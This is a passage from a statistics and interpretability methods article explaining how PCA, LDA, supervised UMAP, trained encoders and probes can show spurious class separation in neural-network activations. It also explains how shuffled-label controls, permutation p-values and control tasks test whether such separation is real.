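The last factor is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. It equals d when all eigenvalues are equal and is close to 1 when a single direction holds nearly all the variance. To predict the false gap in correlated data, we can replace d with the participation ratio. Two random groups of 100 activations each, with 50 effective dimensions, have a gap of about 1 standard deviation, even if the layer has 4,096 dimensions. About 31% of the points then lie closer to the other group's average, and the plot looks like a single cloud.

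Experiments by Cardini and colleagues agree with this. They simulated data with the correlations of two real collections, marmot jaws and vervet skulls. The marmot data produced less false separation, and ten principal components held 90% of their variance, compared with 56 for the vervet data. In another experiment, they varied how fast the eigenvalues of 80 variables fell. When the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k, which they consider similar to many real shape data sets, the participation ratio is about 15. For random groups of 20, this lowers the predicted gap from 2.8 to 1.2 standard deviations.

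A participation ratio computed from few points is too low, because n points can't vary in more than n − 1 directions. For 200 points of independent noise in 4,096 dimensions, the usual calculation returns about 190. With that figure, the formula predicts a gap of 2 standard deviations, but the actual gap is 9. Researchers should estimate the ratio from many more activations than the plot contains, which is usually possible because the activations don't need labels.

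The other complication is that, with three or more groups, a low participation ratio can keep the groups overlapping on the first axis of a plot but leave the second axis almost as misleading as in independent noise. Suppose one direction has as much variance as 300 other directions combined. The participation ratio is about 4, and two random groups of ten would have a gap of about 0.9. With three groups, the first axis mostly follows the dominant direction, and the groups overlap along it. But the second axis must be nearly perpendicular to the first, so it lies among the 300 weaker directions, where the group averages are far apart compared with the scatter. At least one pair of groups is typically five or six standard deviations apart on that axis.

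### Why correlation does not help LDA

LDA also uses the difference between group averages, but it rescales the data first. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, describe Fisher's version for two classes as transforming the data by the pooled within-class covariance and then taking the difference of averages. The transformation shrinks directions where points within a class scatter widely and stretches directions where they scatter little, until the scatter is equal in every direction.

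This rescaling undoes the benefit of correlation, because no direction is weak any more and the effective number of dimensions returns to d. LDA therefore produces exactly the same false gap on correlated Gaussian data as on independent data, provided that no direction has zero variance.

The gap is also larger than √(2d/m), because LDA has to estimate the within-class scatter from the same points. In some directions the points happen to lie closer together than they should, and LDA stretches those directions most. For Gaussian data with n points in two equal classes, the average squared gap is

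(2d/m) × (n − 2)/(n − d − 3).

The second factor grows without limit as d approaches n. The table gives the root-mean-square gap between two random classes of 100 points each, measured in within-class standard deviations.

| Dimensions (d) | Difference of averages, independent data | LDA, independent or correlated data |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 150 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 190 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 199 | 2.0 | No limit |

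For 190 measurements with a participation ratio of 50, between-group PCA would show two random classes about 1 standard deviation apart, and LDA would show them about 10 standard deviations apart.

Researchers can shrink the gap by first reducing the activations to a few principal components. With ten components, the expected gap in this example falls to about 0.5. They can also add a constant to the within-class variance in every direction before rescaling, which limits how much LDA can stretch directions with little variance. As the constant grows, the LDA axis turns towards the difference between the group averages, and the participation ratio matters again.

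### When each class collapses to a single point

In the last row of the LDA table, the number of dimensions has reached n − 1. The scatter within two classes then occupies at most n − 2 directions, which leaves at least one direction with no scatter within either class. All the points in a class project to the same spot on that direction, which statisticians call data piling. Ahn and Marron (2010), in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, studied directions on which the data take only two distinct values, one for each class. There are infinitely many such directions, and the maximal data piling direction is the one that puts the two piles furthest apart.

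For Gaussian noise, the distance between the piles is easy to calculate. The maximal direction is what remains of the difference between the averages after removing every direction in which the points vary within their classes. Of the d dimensions, d − n + 2 remain, so the distance is about

√(2(d − n + 2)/m).

With two random classes of 100 points each in 4,096 dimensions, a projection can collapse each class to a single point and keep the two points 8.8 units apart, almost as far apart as the class averages in the full space (9.05 units). With only 210 dimensions, the two points are about 0.5 units apart, but the separation would look just as perfect in a plot that scales its axes to the data.

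Data piling is the two-class version of the exact fit in the random-months example, where twenty points landed on each of the twelve dots on the clock face. It also extends LDA to high dimensions. Carmichael and Marron note that the maximal data piling direction has the same formula as Fisher's discriminant, but with the covariance of all the data in place of the within-class covariance. When d is less than n − 1, both formulas give the same direction. Above that limit, the ratio that LDA maximises has a denominator of zero. Of the directions with no within-class scatter, the maximal data piling direction is the one that puts the classes farthest apart.

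Support vector machines partly produce the same effect. When the data are projected onto the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary, all the points of a class that lie on the edge of the margin land at the same position. A plot along this direction can therefore show each class with a sharp edge facing the other, even when the data contain no such edge. Carmichael and Marron proved that in high dimensions the hard-margin support vector machine is closely related to maximal data piling applied to a subset of the points.

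New points don't pile up in the same way. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, new draws from the same Gaussian would scatter around the midpoint with a standard deviation of 1, while the piles are 4.4 units away on either side. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) notes that statisticians have not considered the maximal direction a suitable classifier, because it depends too heavily on the fitted data. The paper also describes a second data piling direction, on which independent test points can form two piles as the number of dimensions grows. Such piles would be evidence of a real difference between the classes, unlike piles of fitted points, which appear for any labels once d reaches n − 1.

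## What changes when the projection is nonlinear?

A linear projection needs many dimensions to separate random classes. Suppose 400 points in 50 dimensions are randomly split into two classes of 200. Between-group PCA would show a gap of √(2 × 50/200), or 0.7 standard deviations, so the classes would overlap heavily. A perfect split would be practically impossible for any linear method, because Cover's limit for 50 dimensions is about 100 points.

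Supervised UMAP easily separates data with random labels. A user on the UMAP project's issue tracker generated 400 rows of 50 random zeros and ones, gave each row a random label of 0 or 1, and got two clearly separate groups. The user asked how to tell, in real data, how much of a separation comes from overfitting. The thread also appears on Lightrun as *Supervised dimesion reduction overfitting*.

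### How supervised UMAP uses the labels

McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced the method in *UMAP* (2018). UMAP doesn't look for axes. It links neighbouring points and then arranges all the points in a plane so that linked points end up close together. Without labels, it works as follows:

1. UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours of each point in the original d dimensions. The usual Python package, umap-learn, sets k to 15 by default.
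2. It gives each link a strength of exp(−(r − ρ)/σ), where r is the distance to that neighbour and ρ is the distance to the nearest one. The nearest neighbour therefore gets a strength of 1. UMAP chooses σ separately for each point so that the strengths add up to log₂ k.
3. Two points may have links of different strengths, a and b, in the two directions. UMAP merges them into a single link of strength a + b − ab.
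4. It moves the points around the plane, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart, until closeness in the plane matches the link strengths as well as possible.

Class labels enter just before the layout. In umap-learn's *Source code for umap.umap_*, the program multiplies every link between points of different classes by

exp(−2.5/(1 − t)),

where t is a parameter called target_weight. At the default of 0.5, the factor is about 0.007. Links within a class keep their strength. The program then rescales the links of each point so that the strongest is 1 again.

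In the random data, about half of each point's neighbours belong to the other class. The factor reduces the other class's share of the total link strength from a half to about 1%. The layout step therefore starts from two groups of about 200 points, with strong links inside each group and almost none between them, and it pushes the groups apart. The number of dimensions does not appear in the factor, so having few dimensions gives no protection. (Ordinary UMAP and t-SNE can also draw clusters that the data do not contain, but that is a separate fault, because labels play no part in it.)

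Every pair of classes gets the same factor, so the data still influence which islands end up side by side. In the UMAP tutorial's labelled plot of clothing, the types of footwear stayed near one another, although the labels don't mark them as related. The relative position of the islands is therefore better evidence about the data than the gaps between them.

### A target weight of zero does not remove the labels

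In October 2021, jc-healy, one of UMAP's maintainers, gave the user an intuitive explanation. Supervised UMAP combines two embeddings, and in this example one has perfect clusters and the other is random noise. The maintainer suggested lowering target_weight to reduce the labels' influence, but reported that the points still formed two distinct blobs at the minimum of 0 because the features contained so little structure.

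The formula also helps to explain this result. With t = 0 the factor is exp(−2.5), or 0.08, so links between classes still lose 92% of their strength. umap-learn's *UMAP API Guide* describes a value of 0 as weighting "predominantly on data" and the default of 0.5 as an equal balance between data and labels, but at 0.5 links between classes lose more than 99% of their strength. No value of the parameter removes the influence of class labels, so a researcher who wants a plot without it has to leave the labels out of the fit.

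Using fewer neighbours does not solve the problem either. The maintainer put random labels on 400 points from a "Swiss roll", a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions, and again set target_weight to 0. Reducing the number of neighbours from 15 to 5 weakened the structure that came from the labels, but it also tore the sheet apart.

For numeric labels such as dates or prices, the program does build a second graph, which links points with similar label values. Zhang, Ding and Jin (2026), in *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods*, give the rule for combining the graphs. If a link has strength w in the data graph and v in the label graph, its combined strength for t below 0.5 is

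w × v^(t/(1 − t)).

At t = 0 the exponent is zero, so v drops out. This removes numeric labels from the formula but leaves a twelvefold penalty on links between classes.

By default, umap-learn treats all labels as categories, even numeric ones. If every point has a different value, each point becomes its own class. All links then shrink by the same factor, and the rescaling restores them. When Zhang, Ding and Jin ran this version, its errors on new points were almost the same as those of UMAP without labels.

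### Where new points land

UMAP finds a new point's nearest neighbours among the fitted points in the original d dimensions, then places the new point near them in the plot. It doesn't use the new point's label. If the fitted labels were random, a new point's label will match that of the group it joins only about half the time.

uwot's *Metric Learning with UMAP*, a guide to an R version of the method, gives figures for real classes. It fitted 60,000 clothing images and placed 10,000 new ones. For 83% of the new images, the nearest fitted image in the supervised plot had the correct class, compared with 71% in a plot made without labels. On the original pixels, without any projection, the figure was 85%. The labels helped the plot keep information that was already in the pixels, but they didn't add any.

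The guide also notes that the clusters of new images stayed well separated, although about one in six of the new images had a nearest fitted neighbour of the wrong class. New points can inherit gaps from the fitted layout, so a gap between groups of held-out points is weaker evidence than whether their colours match those of the fitted points around them.

Hiding some of the labels during the fit gives a similar check. The program weakens all of an unlabelled point's links equally and then rescales them, so the point's neighbours in the data largely determine where it goes. The user on the issue tracker tried this and found that it worked somewhat, but left too few labelled points in a small data set. In the posted code, `testMetadata_masked=testMetadata` does not create a copy, which is the same mistake as in the UMAP tutorial's galaxy example. Hiding 50 labels therefore also deletes them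 from the colouring, so the plot can't show whether those points landed with their own class.

For numeric labels, Zhang, Ding and Jin measured how well the plotted positions predict the label. In one of their simulations, ten of 500 independent features affected the label. They fitted each method on 500 points, placed another 500 in the plane, and predicted each new point's label from the fitted points near it. The table shows the mean squared error, averaged over 100 simulated data sets.

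| Method | Labels used in the fit | Error on fitted points | Error on new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | No | 3.85 | 7.76 |
| UMAP | No | 3.72 | 7.92 |
| Supervised UMAP, labels cut into five classes | Yes | 2.17 | 8.56 |
| Supervised UMAP, numeric labels | Yes | 0.20 | 9.89 |
| Sliced inverse regression, a linear relative of LDA | Yes | 1.25 | 5.65 |
| Kernel sliced inverse regression, its nonlinear version | Yes | 0.11 | 11.55 |

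With numeric labels, supervised UMAP looked almost perfect on the fitted points. Its error there was below 0.25, the variance of the random noise in the labels, and no method could achieve an error that low on new data. On new points it did worse than UMAP without labels, as it did in all nine simulations with numeric labels.

Comparing the linear and nonlinear versions of sliced inverse regression tests the effect of nonlinearity more directly, because both use the labels in the same way. The nonlinear version reduced the error on fitted points by 91% and doubled the error on new ones. The linear version had the lowest error on new points of all the methods in this simulation, so the labels contained useful information.

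Zhang, Ding and Jin report that supervised UMAP performs well with class labels, but they suggest that it can use numeric labels only where a point's neighbours in the data are also its neighbours in label value. With 500 points and 15 neighbours of each kind, the two sets of neighbours would share less than one point on average by chance.

### Networks can memorise random labels

Some researchers train a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each activation into plot coordinates. Unlike standard UMAP, an encoder is an explicit function that applies to new points. It can also be flexible enough to memorise the label of every point it was trained on.

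Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that image classifiers can fit random labels. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) with random ones and trained standard networks without changing the settings. The Inception network matched the random labels on 100% of the training images but scored 9.8% on test images, about the same as guessing. With the real labels and no regularisation, it scored 100% on training images and 86% on test images. The networks also fitted images made of pure Gaussian noise, and learned them faster than real photographs with random labels. On ImageNet, which has about a million images and 1,000 classes, a network learned 95% of the random labels.

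They also randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly whatever fraction was random, but the test error rose steadily towards chance as that fraction grew. A plot of perfectly sorted training images would therefore not show whether none, half or all of the labels were random. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), published ten years later, still treats it as a puzzle that networks flexible enough to do this also generalise well from real labels.

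Reducing the activations to a small number of dimensions, d, limits a linear map but not a network. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n distinct points in d dimensions. Their construction uses d weights to project the points onto a line and the other 2n to define a zigzag function along that line that passes through every target. It therefore works even when d is 1.

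A second plotted axis needs another n weights, so a network with 3 × 240 + 5 = 725 weights can map 240 random points in five dimensions onto a perfect ring, even with the months assigned at random. A linear map from five dimensions would reproduce only about 2% of the variance of those targets. Reducing the activations to five principal components, as Engels and colleagues did, would therefore not prevent an encoder from fitting random labels.

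Regularisation doesn't reliably prevent memorisation either. Weight decay penalises large weights, much as the ridge penalty does. With weight decay, Inception still fitted CIFAR-10 images with random labels, but the older AlexNet no longer did. Researchers therefore need to test their own encoder and settings on shuffled labels.

### Clusters in the last layer

Researchers also plot the last layer of a classifier that they did not train for plotting. A linear rule turns this layer's activations into the classifier's answer, so if the network classifies every training image correctly, the activations for those images must be linearly separable by class, even if the labels are random.

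Training often goes further and produces *neural collapse*, in which the activations of each class shrink to a single point and these points form the corners of a regular simplex. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) explains this with a simplified model in which the last-layer activations are free variables, chosen to minimize the training loss. Because the model does not include the images, it predicts the same simplex for random labels, as long as the network is flexible enough to put each activation wherever the loss is lowest. Between-group PCA produces the same shape from random groups, but with scatter around the corners.

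*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions for perfect collapse, including that there are at most d + 1 classes and that very similar points share a label. If the data contain near-duplicates, random labels violate the condition on similar points, which should make collapse harder to reach. Exact duplicates with different labels make perfect collapse impossible.

PCA doesn't prevent label leakage here, because the labels had already shaped the activations during training. The clusters are a real property of the network, but they don't show that the classes differ in a way that carries over to new images. Shuffling the labels after training would not expose the problem, because the clusters would stay in place and only their colours would mix. This could make the original plot look more convincing. A proper control has to retrain the network on the shuffled labels.

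Earlier layers may be less affected. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels and then fine-tuned them on new images. The initial training sometimes helped, so the networks had learned something about the images themselves. In other cases it hurt, and the paper's explanation is that later layers had specialised.

### CEBRA and its shuffled-label controls

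*Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023) introduced CEBRA, an encoder of this kind that neuroscientists use to study how brain activity relates to behaviour. When CEBRA uses behavioural labels, such as an animal's position, it pairs each reference moment in a recording with a "positive" moment that has a similar label. It also picks many "negative" moments, usually at random. The network learns to place the reference close to the positive and far from the negatives. Another mode, CEBRA-Time, picks positives by closeness in time and uses no behavioural labels.

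Their main example uses recordings of 48 to 120 neurons per rat from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, while the rats ran back and forth on a 1.6-metre track. With position and direction as labels, the embedding formed a smooth loop. Schneider and colleagues then shuffled the labels and trained again:

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Smooth loop | No visible structure |
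| R² for decoding position | 73% | −50% |
| Median decoding error | 5.8 cm | 44.7 cm |
| Topology | Ring | Sphere |

The shuffled embedding has the topology of a sphere because CEBRA normally scales every point to the same distance from the centre. Points scattered at random then cover the whole surface.

The decoding scores can't rule out memorisation. Schneider and colleagues measured them on held-out laps, where an encoder that had memorised shuffled labels would also fail, just as Inception failed on new images. The loss is more informative, because a memorising encoder would reach a low value even with shuffled labels. In their experiments, the loss stayed considerably higher with shuffled labels than with real ones. Together with the lack of structure in the embedding, this suggests that the encoder had not memorised the shuffled labels.

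They also state that if the labels have no real relationship to the neural activity, "CEBRA will not learn a structured embedding". This can't be true for every encoder and every finite recording. Each moment in the recording keeps the same shuffled label throughout training, so a large enough network could memorise where to place it in the embedding. Their controls show that this did not happen with their encoder, amount of data and training time. Anyone who uses a larger network or a shorter recording needs to repeat the controls.

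CEBRA-Time provides separate evidence that the loop is real, because it also found a ring without using position or direction. Closeness in time can explain why each lap forms a continuous path, but the information that makes different laps follow the same path has to come from the neurons, since nothing in the training marks a place on one lap as the same place on the next.

Later studies have adopted these controls in varying forms. *Dyadic Neural Dynamics* (2025), which applied CEBRA to EEG recordings from pairs of people, shuffled the labels in one run and the brain data in another, and found no meaningful embedding in either. It also made random 50-millisecond cuts in the recordings to check that the structure did not come from joining separate files. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* trained CEBRA on three trials from 24 or 19 neurons, for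 up to 100,000 steps. Memorisation is a serious risk with so little data, and the study also fitted models to shuffled labels.

*Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits* compared its embeddings with ones from shuffled neural data. It also permuted the data 1,000 times and tested an already trained behaviour classifier on each permutation. This test shows how well the classifier scores by chance, but not whether a new encoder trained on the permuted data could produce structure.

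## How is a shuffled-label control run, and what does it test?

Shuffling the labels breaks any connection between labels and activations but leaves everything else about the data unchanged. If the method still draws clusters or a ring, that connection cannot be what produced them. A full control has five steps:

1. Before looking at any results, choose a number that measures what the picture should show. It could be the stress of held-out points, the gap between two classes or the accuracy of a probe on held-out points.
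2. Run the analysis with the real labels and record the number.
3. Shuffle the labels among the points, so that each class keeps its size.
4. Repeat every step of the analysis that used the labels and record the number again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and count the shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels.

Wei and colleagues ran this control on two samples from the same Gaussian. The separation under the real labels fell near the middle of the separations from 100 shuffles.

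The number chosen in step 1 determines which differences the test can detect. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues drew one sample from a Gaussian and the other from a distribution with the same mean but a wider spread. The distance between the projected averages was about the same for real and shuffled labels. But when they divided that distance by the scatter within the groups, the result was larger for the real labels than for most of the shuffles. The own-label term in the PLS formula explains this, because it places points of similar length close together. Each real class contains points of similar length, so it looks tighter in the projection than a shuffled class, which mixes short and long points. Both results are correct, because the samples differ in spread but not in centre. A researcher who measures cluster tightness can therefore get a significant result even when the classes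 have the same centre.

### How does the count become a p-value?

If b of m shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why one is added to both the numerator and the denominator. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is one more random labelling. Its score is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 scores, so the chance that it ranks in the top b + 1 is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

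Suppose a researcher fits a ring to date prompts and gets a held-out stress of 0.31. The researcher then shuffles the dates 999 times and refits the ring each time. Lower stress is better, so b is the number of shuffles with a stress of 0.31 or less. If b is 4, p = 5/1,000 = 0.005. If b is 0, p = 0.001, the smallest value possible with 999 shuffles.

Many programs divide b by m instead, which gives p = 0 when no shuffle does as well as the real labelling. Phipson and Smyth point out that p cannot be zero, since the real labelling is itself one of the possible arrangements. The error matters most when there are few shuffles. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, meaningless labels pass 9.5% of the time by their formula. The error also matters when there are many tests. If someone tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero by chance, and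 no correction for multiple testing can remove them. The same would happen with 30,000 neurons of a language model.

The formula requires the shuffles to be distinct from one another and from the real labelling, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains. Programs usually draw shuffles independently, so repeats can occur. The p-value is then slightly too large, which makes false positives less likely.

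When a data set has few possible arrangements, they limit how small the p-value can be, however many shuffles are run. Seven weekdays have 360 distinct circular orders, so with one activation for each day, a test of their order around a ring cannot give a p-value below 1/360, or about 0.003. Four seasons have only three distinct circular orders, so even a perfect ring of seasons would get p = 1/3.

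### Repeating every choice that used the labels

Steps that don't use labels, such as PCA on all the activations, give the same result for every shuffle, so a researcher can run them once. For each shuffle, the researcher has to repeat every step that uses labels, even if it comes long before the plot.

Selecting neurons is one such step. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside language models when they repeat themselves or flatter the user. They trained a classifier to tell examples with the behaviour from examples without it, kept the few neurons it relied on most, and then found a few main directions of variation among those neurons. The resulting chart can look unsupervised because the last step uses no labels, but the classifier had already used the labels to choose the neurons. A shuffled-label control would therefore require retraining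 the classifier for every shuffle.

A calculation with pure noise shows why the coordinates need to be chosen again for each shuffle. Suppose a researcher has two classes of 100 random points each in 4,096 dimensions, and keeps the 50 coordinates on which the class averages differ most. On the first principal component of those coordinates, the classes are about 2.4 standard deviations apart. If the researcher shuffles the labels but keeps the same 50 coordinates, the points stay in place and only their labels change. The gap falls to about 0.14, so the control seems to confirm the finding. If the researcher chooses 50 new coordinates for each shuffle, the gap is about 2.4 every time.

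Choices made by eye, such as which principal components Engels and colleagues plotted, must also be repeated for every shuffle. To test such a plot, a researcher would need a rule for scoring how circular the points look and a program to pick the best-scoring pair of components each time.

Another common choice is which layer to report. If a model has 36 layers and the researcher reports only the best one, comparing that score with shuffles of the same layer overstates its significance. If the layers were independent, meaningless labels would reach p = 0.05 in at least one of them 84% of the time. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but it is hard to calculate. The simplest solution is to apply each set of shuffled labels to all 36 layers, keep the best score from each set, and compare the best real score with those. The same applies to searches over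 token positions, penalties and candidate shapes.

### Which labels can change places?

The test assumes that if the labels were unrelated to the representations, any shuffled arrangement would have been as likely as the real one. Statisticians call this assumption *exchangeability*, and it often fails for prompts that share a word or a template.

Suppose a researcher places 24 nouns in 20 sentences each and colours the 480 activations by the category of the noun. Activations for the same noun resemble one another, and we assume that the noun accounts for half the variance. The researcher then replaces the categories with two random groups of 12 nouns. All 20 sentences with a given noun stay in the same group, so the group averages differ by whatever distinguishes one set of nouns from the other. Shuffling the 480 labels individually spreads each noun over both groups and nearly removes this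 difference. The averages of the random noun groups are about three times as far apart as those under the shuffled labels. In a high-dimensional layer, almost any arbitrary division of the nouns would therefore get p = 0.001 when tested against individually shuffled labels.

The solution is to shuffle labels by noun, so that all 20 sentences for a noun get the same label. There are 2.7 million ways to choose 12 nouns out of 24, which is plenty for a test. But the researcher still has only 24 independent units, not 480, and adding more sentences for the same nouns would not increase that number.

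Grouping matters for error bars too. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested language models on sentences built from a limited set of templates. To calculate confidence intervals, they resampled the templates and then the sentences within each one, so that sentences from the same template stayed together.

In other data sets, the labels vary within a group, and they should be shuffled only within that group. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would lead to the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves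 the success rate at each position. Probes trained on the real labels still scored higher than those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases. The average advantage was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

*ReplayLens* (2026), a study of how AI agents use outcomes, also shuffled its training labels separately within 192 blocks and left the held-out labels unchanged. It used five shuffles, which can show how much the fit depends on the labels but cannot give a p-value below 1/6.

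Brain recordings raise a similar problem, because moments close together in time have similar activity and similar labels. Shuffling the labels of individual moments destroys this continuity, while shifting the whole series of labels by a random amount of time mostly preserves it.

### One shuffled plot beside the real one

A researcher can also run the control visually by placing a plot fitted to shuffled labels next to the real one. The shuffled plot should be coloured by the shuffled labels, because with the original colours it would look like a mixture even if it separated the shuffled classes perfectly. Both plots also need the same scale, so that any difference in size is visible.

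If even one plot made with shuffled labels shows clusters as clean as those in the original, then clean clusters are no evidence that the classes differ. A shuffled plot with less distinct clusters offers only weak support for a finding, because the p-value from a single shuffle can't be lower than 1/2.

Buja, Cook and colleagues, in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, turned this comparison into a formal test, in which a plot replaces the test statistic and a human viewer replaces the statistical test. In the usual version, called a lineup, a viewer who has not seen the data looks at 20 plots and picks the one that differs most from the rest. One plot shows the real data, and the other 19 come from data with no real pattern. If the real data have no pattern either, the viewer picks the real plot with probability 1/20. Using several viewers makes the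 test stronger, but the calculation must account for them all judging the same plots (*Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models*, 2015). Viewers can also explain what made a plot stand out, which a p-value does not show.

A supervised projection must be fitted separately for each of the 19 plots. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014) describes lineups of this kind, in which the program permuted the groups and then searched again for the projection that best separated them.

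Course slides from CUSO (2015), a Swiss doctoral programme, introduce the method with an LDA plot of 48 paper wasps in four groups of 12, such as queens and workers. The plot uses 40 randomly selected measurements of gene activity. The slide includes the question "Is the separation real?" With so few wasps per measurement, LDA would put any two random groups about 10 standard deviations apart, so the separation alone doesn't show whether the groups really differ. Roy Chowdhury (2014), in *Explorations of the lineup protocol for visual inference*, applied lineups to gene data from a published paper and concluded that the paper's claim of real separation was wrong.

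Viewers can also miss real differences. *Measure of Strength of Evidence for Visually Observed Differences between Subpopulations* (2021) warns that people looking at a plot are bad at accounting for sample size and high-dimensional variation. Suppose two classes of 100 points in 4,096 dimensions have true centres 3 standard deviations apart. Plotted along the line through their sample averages, the classes would be about 9.5 standard deviations apart. Shuffled labels would give gaps of about 9.05, varying by about 0.1. A viewer could hardly tell these plots apart, but a test with 999 shuffles would probably give p = 0.001.

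Even with a significant result, most of the plotted gap of 9.5 standard deviations would come from fitting the axis to these particular points. On new points, the same axis would separate the classes by only about 0.9 standard deviations.

### When every shuffle does as well as the real labels

In the last example, the number came from the fitted points and was still informative, because the real difference added to the false one. Some other numbers are uninformative because they are already perfect with shuffled labels. For example, when there are no more points than dimensions, a linear fit has zero stress on the fitted points for the real months and for all 999 shuffles. Every shuffle does at least as well as the real labels, so b = 999 and p = 1.

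The test has no power here, because the stress on the fitted points is zero in every case. The p-value would be 1 even if the activations formed a perfect calendar ring, so the researcher needs a different statistic to tell whether the months have any structure.

Rounding error can hide the problem. Even when the true stress is zero, a computer rarely returns exactly zero, and may give 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the real labels and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a shuffle. Ranking these values produces an arbitrary p-value, so a program should count them as ties.

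Even when every labelling fits the training data perfectly, held-out stress can separate real labels from shuffled ones, because shuffled labels don't help to place new points. The size of the map's coefficients can also separate them, because labels that follow the main directions of variation in the data need smaller coefficients than random labels do. When there are more points (n) than dimensions (d), training R² is useful too, because shuffled labels reach only about d/n and real labels can score clearly higher.

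Even with a good measure, the shuffled-label control tests only whether the labels and activations are related in some way. If the activations formed twelve separate clusters, one per month, in no particular order, they would still have lower held-out stress than every shuffle, because each month's average would land near its target on the ring. Testing the calendar order requires the scrambled-order baseline, which keeps each month's points together and changes only the months' positions on the ring.

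### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers who study language models often use another kind of random label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examined probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Such a probe can use grammatical information in the activation, or it can identify the word and output the tag usually paired with it in the training data.

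Hewitt and Liang measured how well a probe can memorise words by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. Each word keeps its tag throughout the training and test sentences. They call this a *control task*, and define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tag for each word | Selectivity |
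|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large network is nearly as good at learning arbitrary tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Dropout, the most common way to regularise such probes, did not reliably help.

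Shuffling the labels of individual points would instead give the same word different tags in different sentences. A probe could then learn nothing that applied to new sentences, and its test accuracy would fall to the level of guessing. That would show that the real tags are related to the activations, but not whether the probe relies on grammar or on word identity. In a control task, recognising the word is enough to score well on the test sentences, and the highest possible score is roughly the share of test words that also appear in training. The control task therefore measures how much of the accuracy memorising words could explain, and a high score on it does not mean that the real labels are meaningless.

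Selectivity can also change comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that this may explain the probe's slightly higher accuracy there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of control tasks because they make a word like "love" always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. The best strategy for a control task is pure memorisation, so it does not resemble the task it is supposed to calibrate. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions how the results are interpreted. It tested a probe that works by prompting the model itself, which scored 74.5% on the control task. That score would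 make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random tags, when in fact they contain the word's identity, which determines its tag.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise many separate facts needs more bits, even if its final accuracy is high.

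Control tasks are still used, but papers describe them differently. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the original design, assigning one random tag to each word. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task only as assigning random labels to inputs, which could equally mean an ordinary shuffle. Readers need to know which one a paper used, because a control accuracy of 70% is normal for a control task but would be a warning sign after a shuffle. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* both shuffles labels within each position and runs a control task that gives each position one fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting a state's position in the reasoning.

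### A signal that PCA did not show

Shuffled labels and PCA lead to different impressions in a study of temporal preference. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for a difference between short-term and long-term options in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model with 36 layers and 2,560 dimensions. Their "implicit" dataset avoids words about time. One pair contrasts "Firefighting and troubleshooting" with "Culture-building and capability development".

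The first two principal components did not separate the two kinds of option, and the first explained only 2–5% of the variance. But a linear probe reached 99.2% accuracy on held-out prompts at layer 26. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 50% at every layer.

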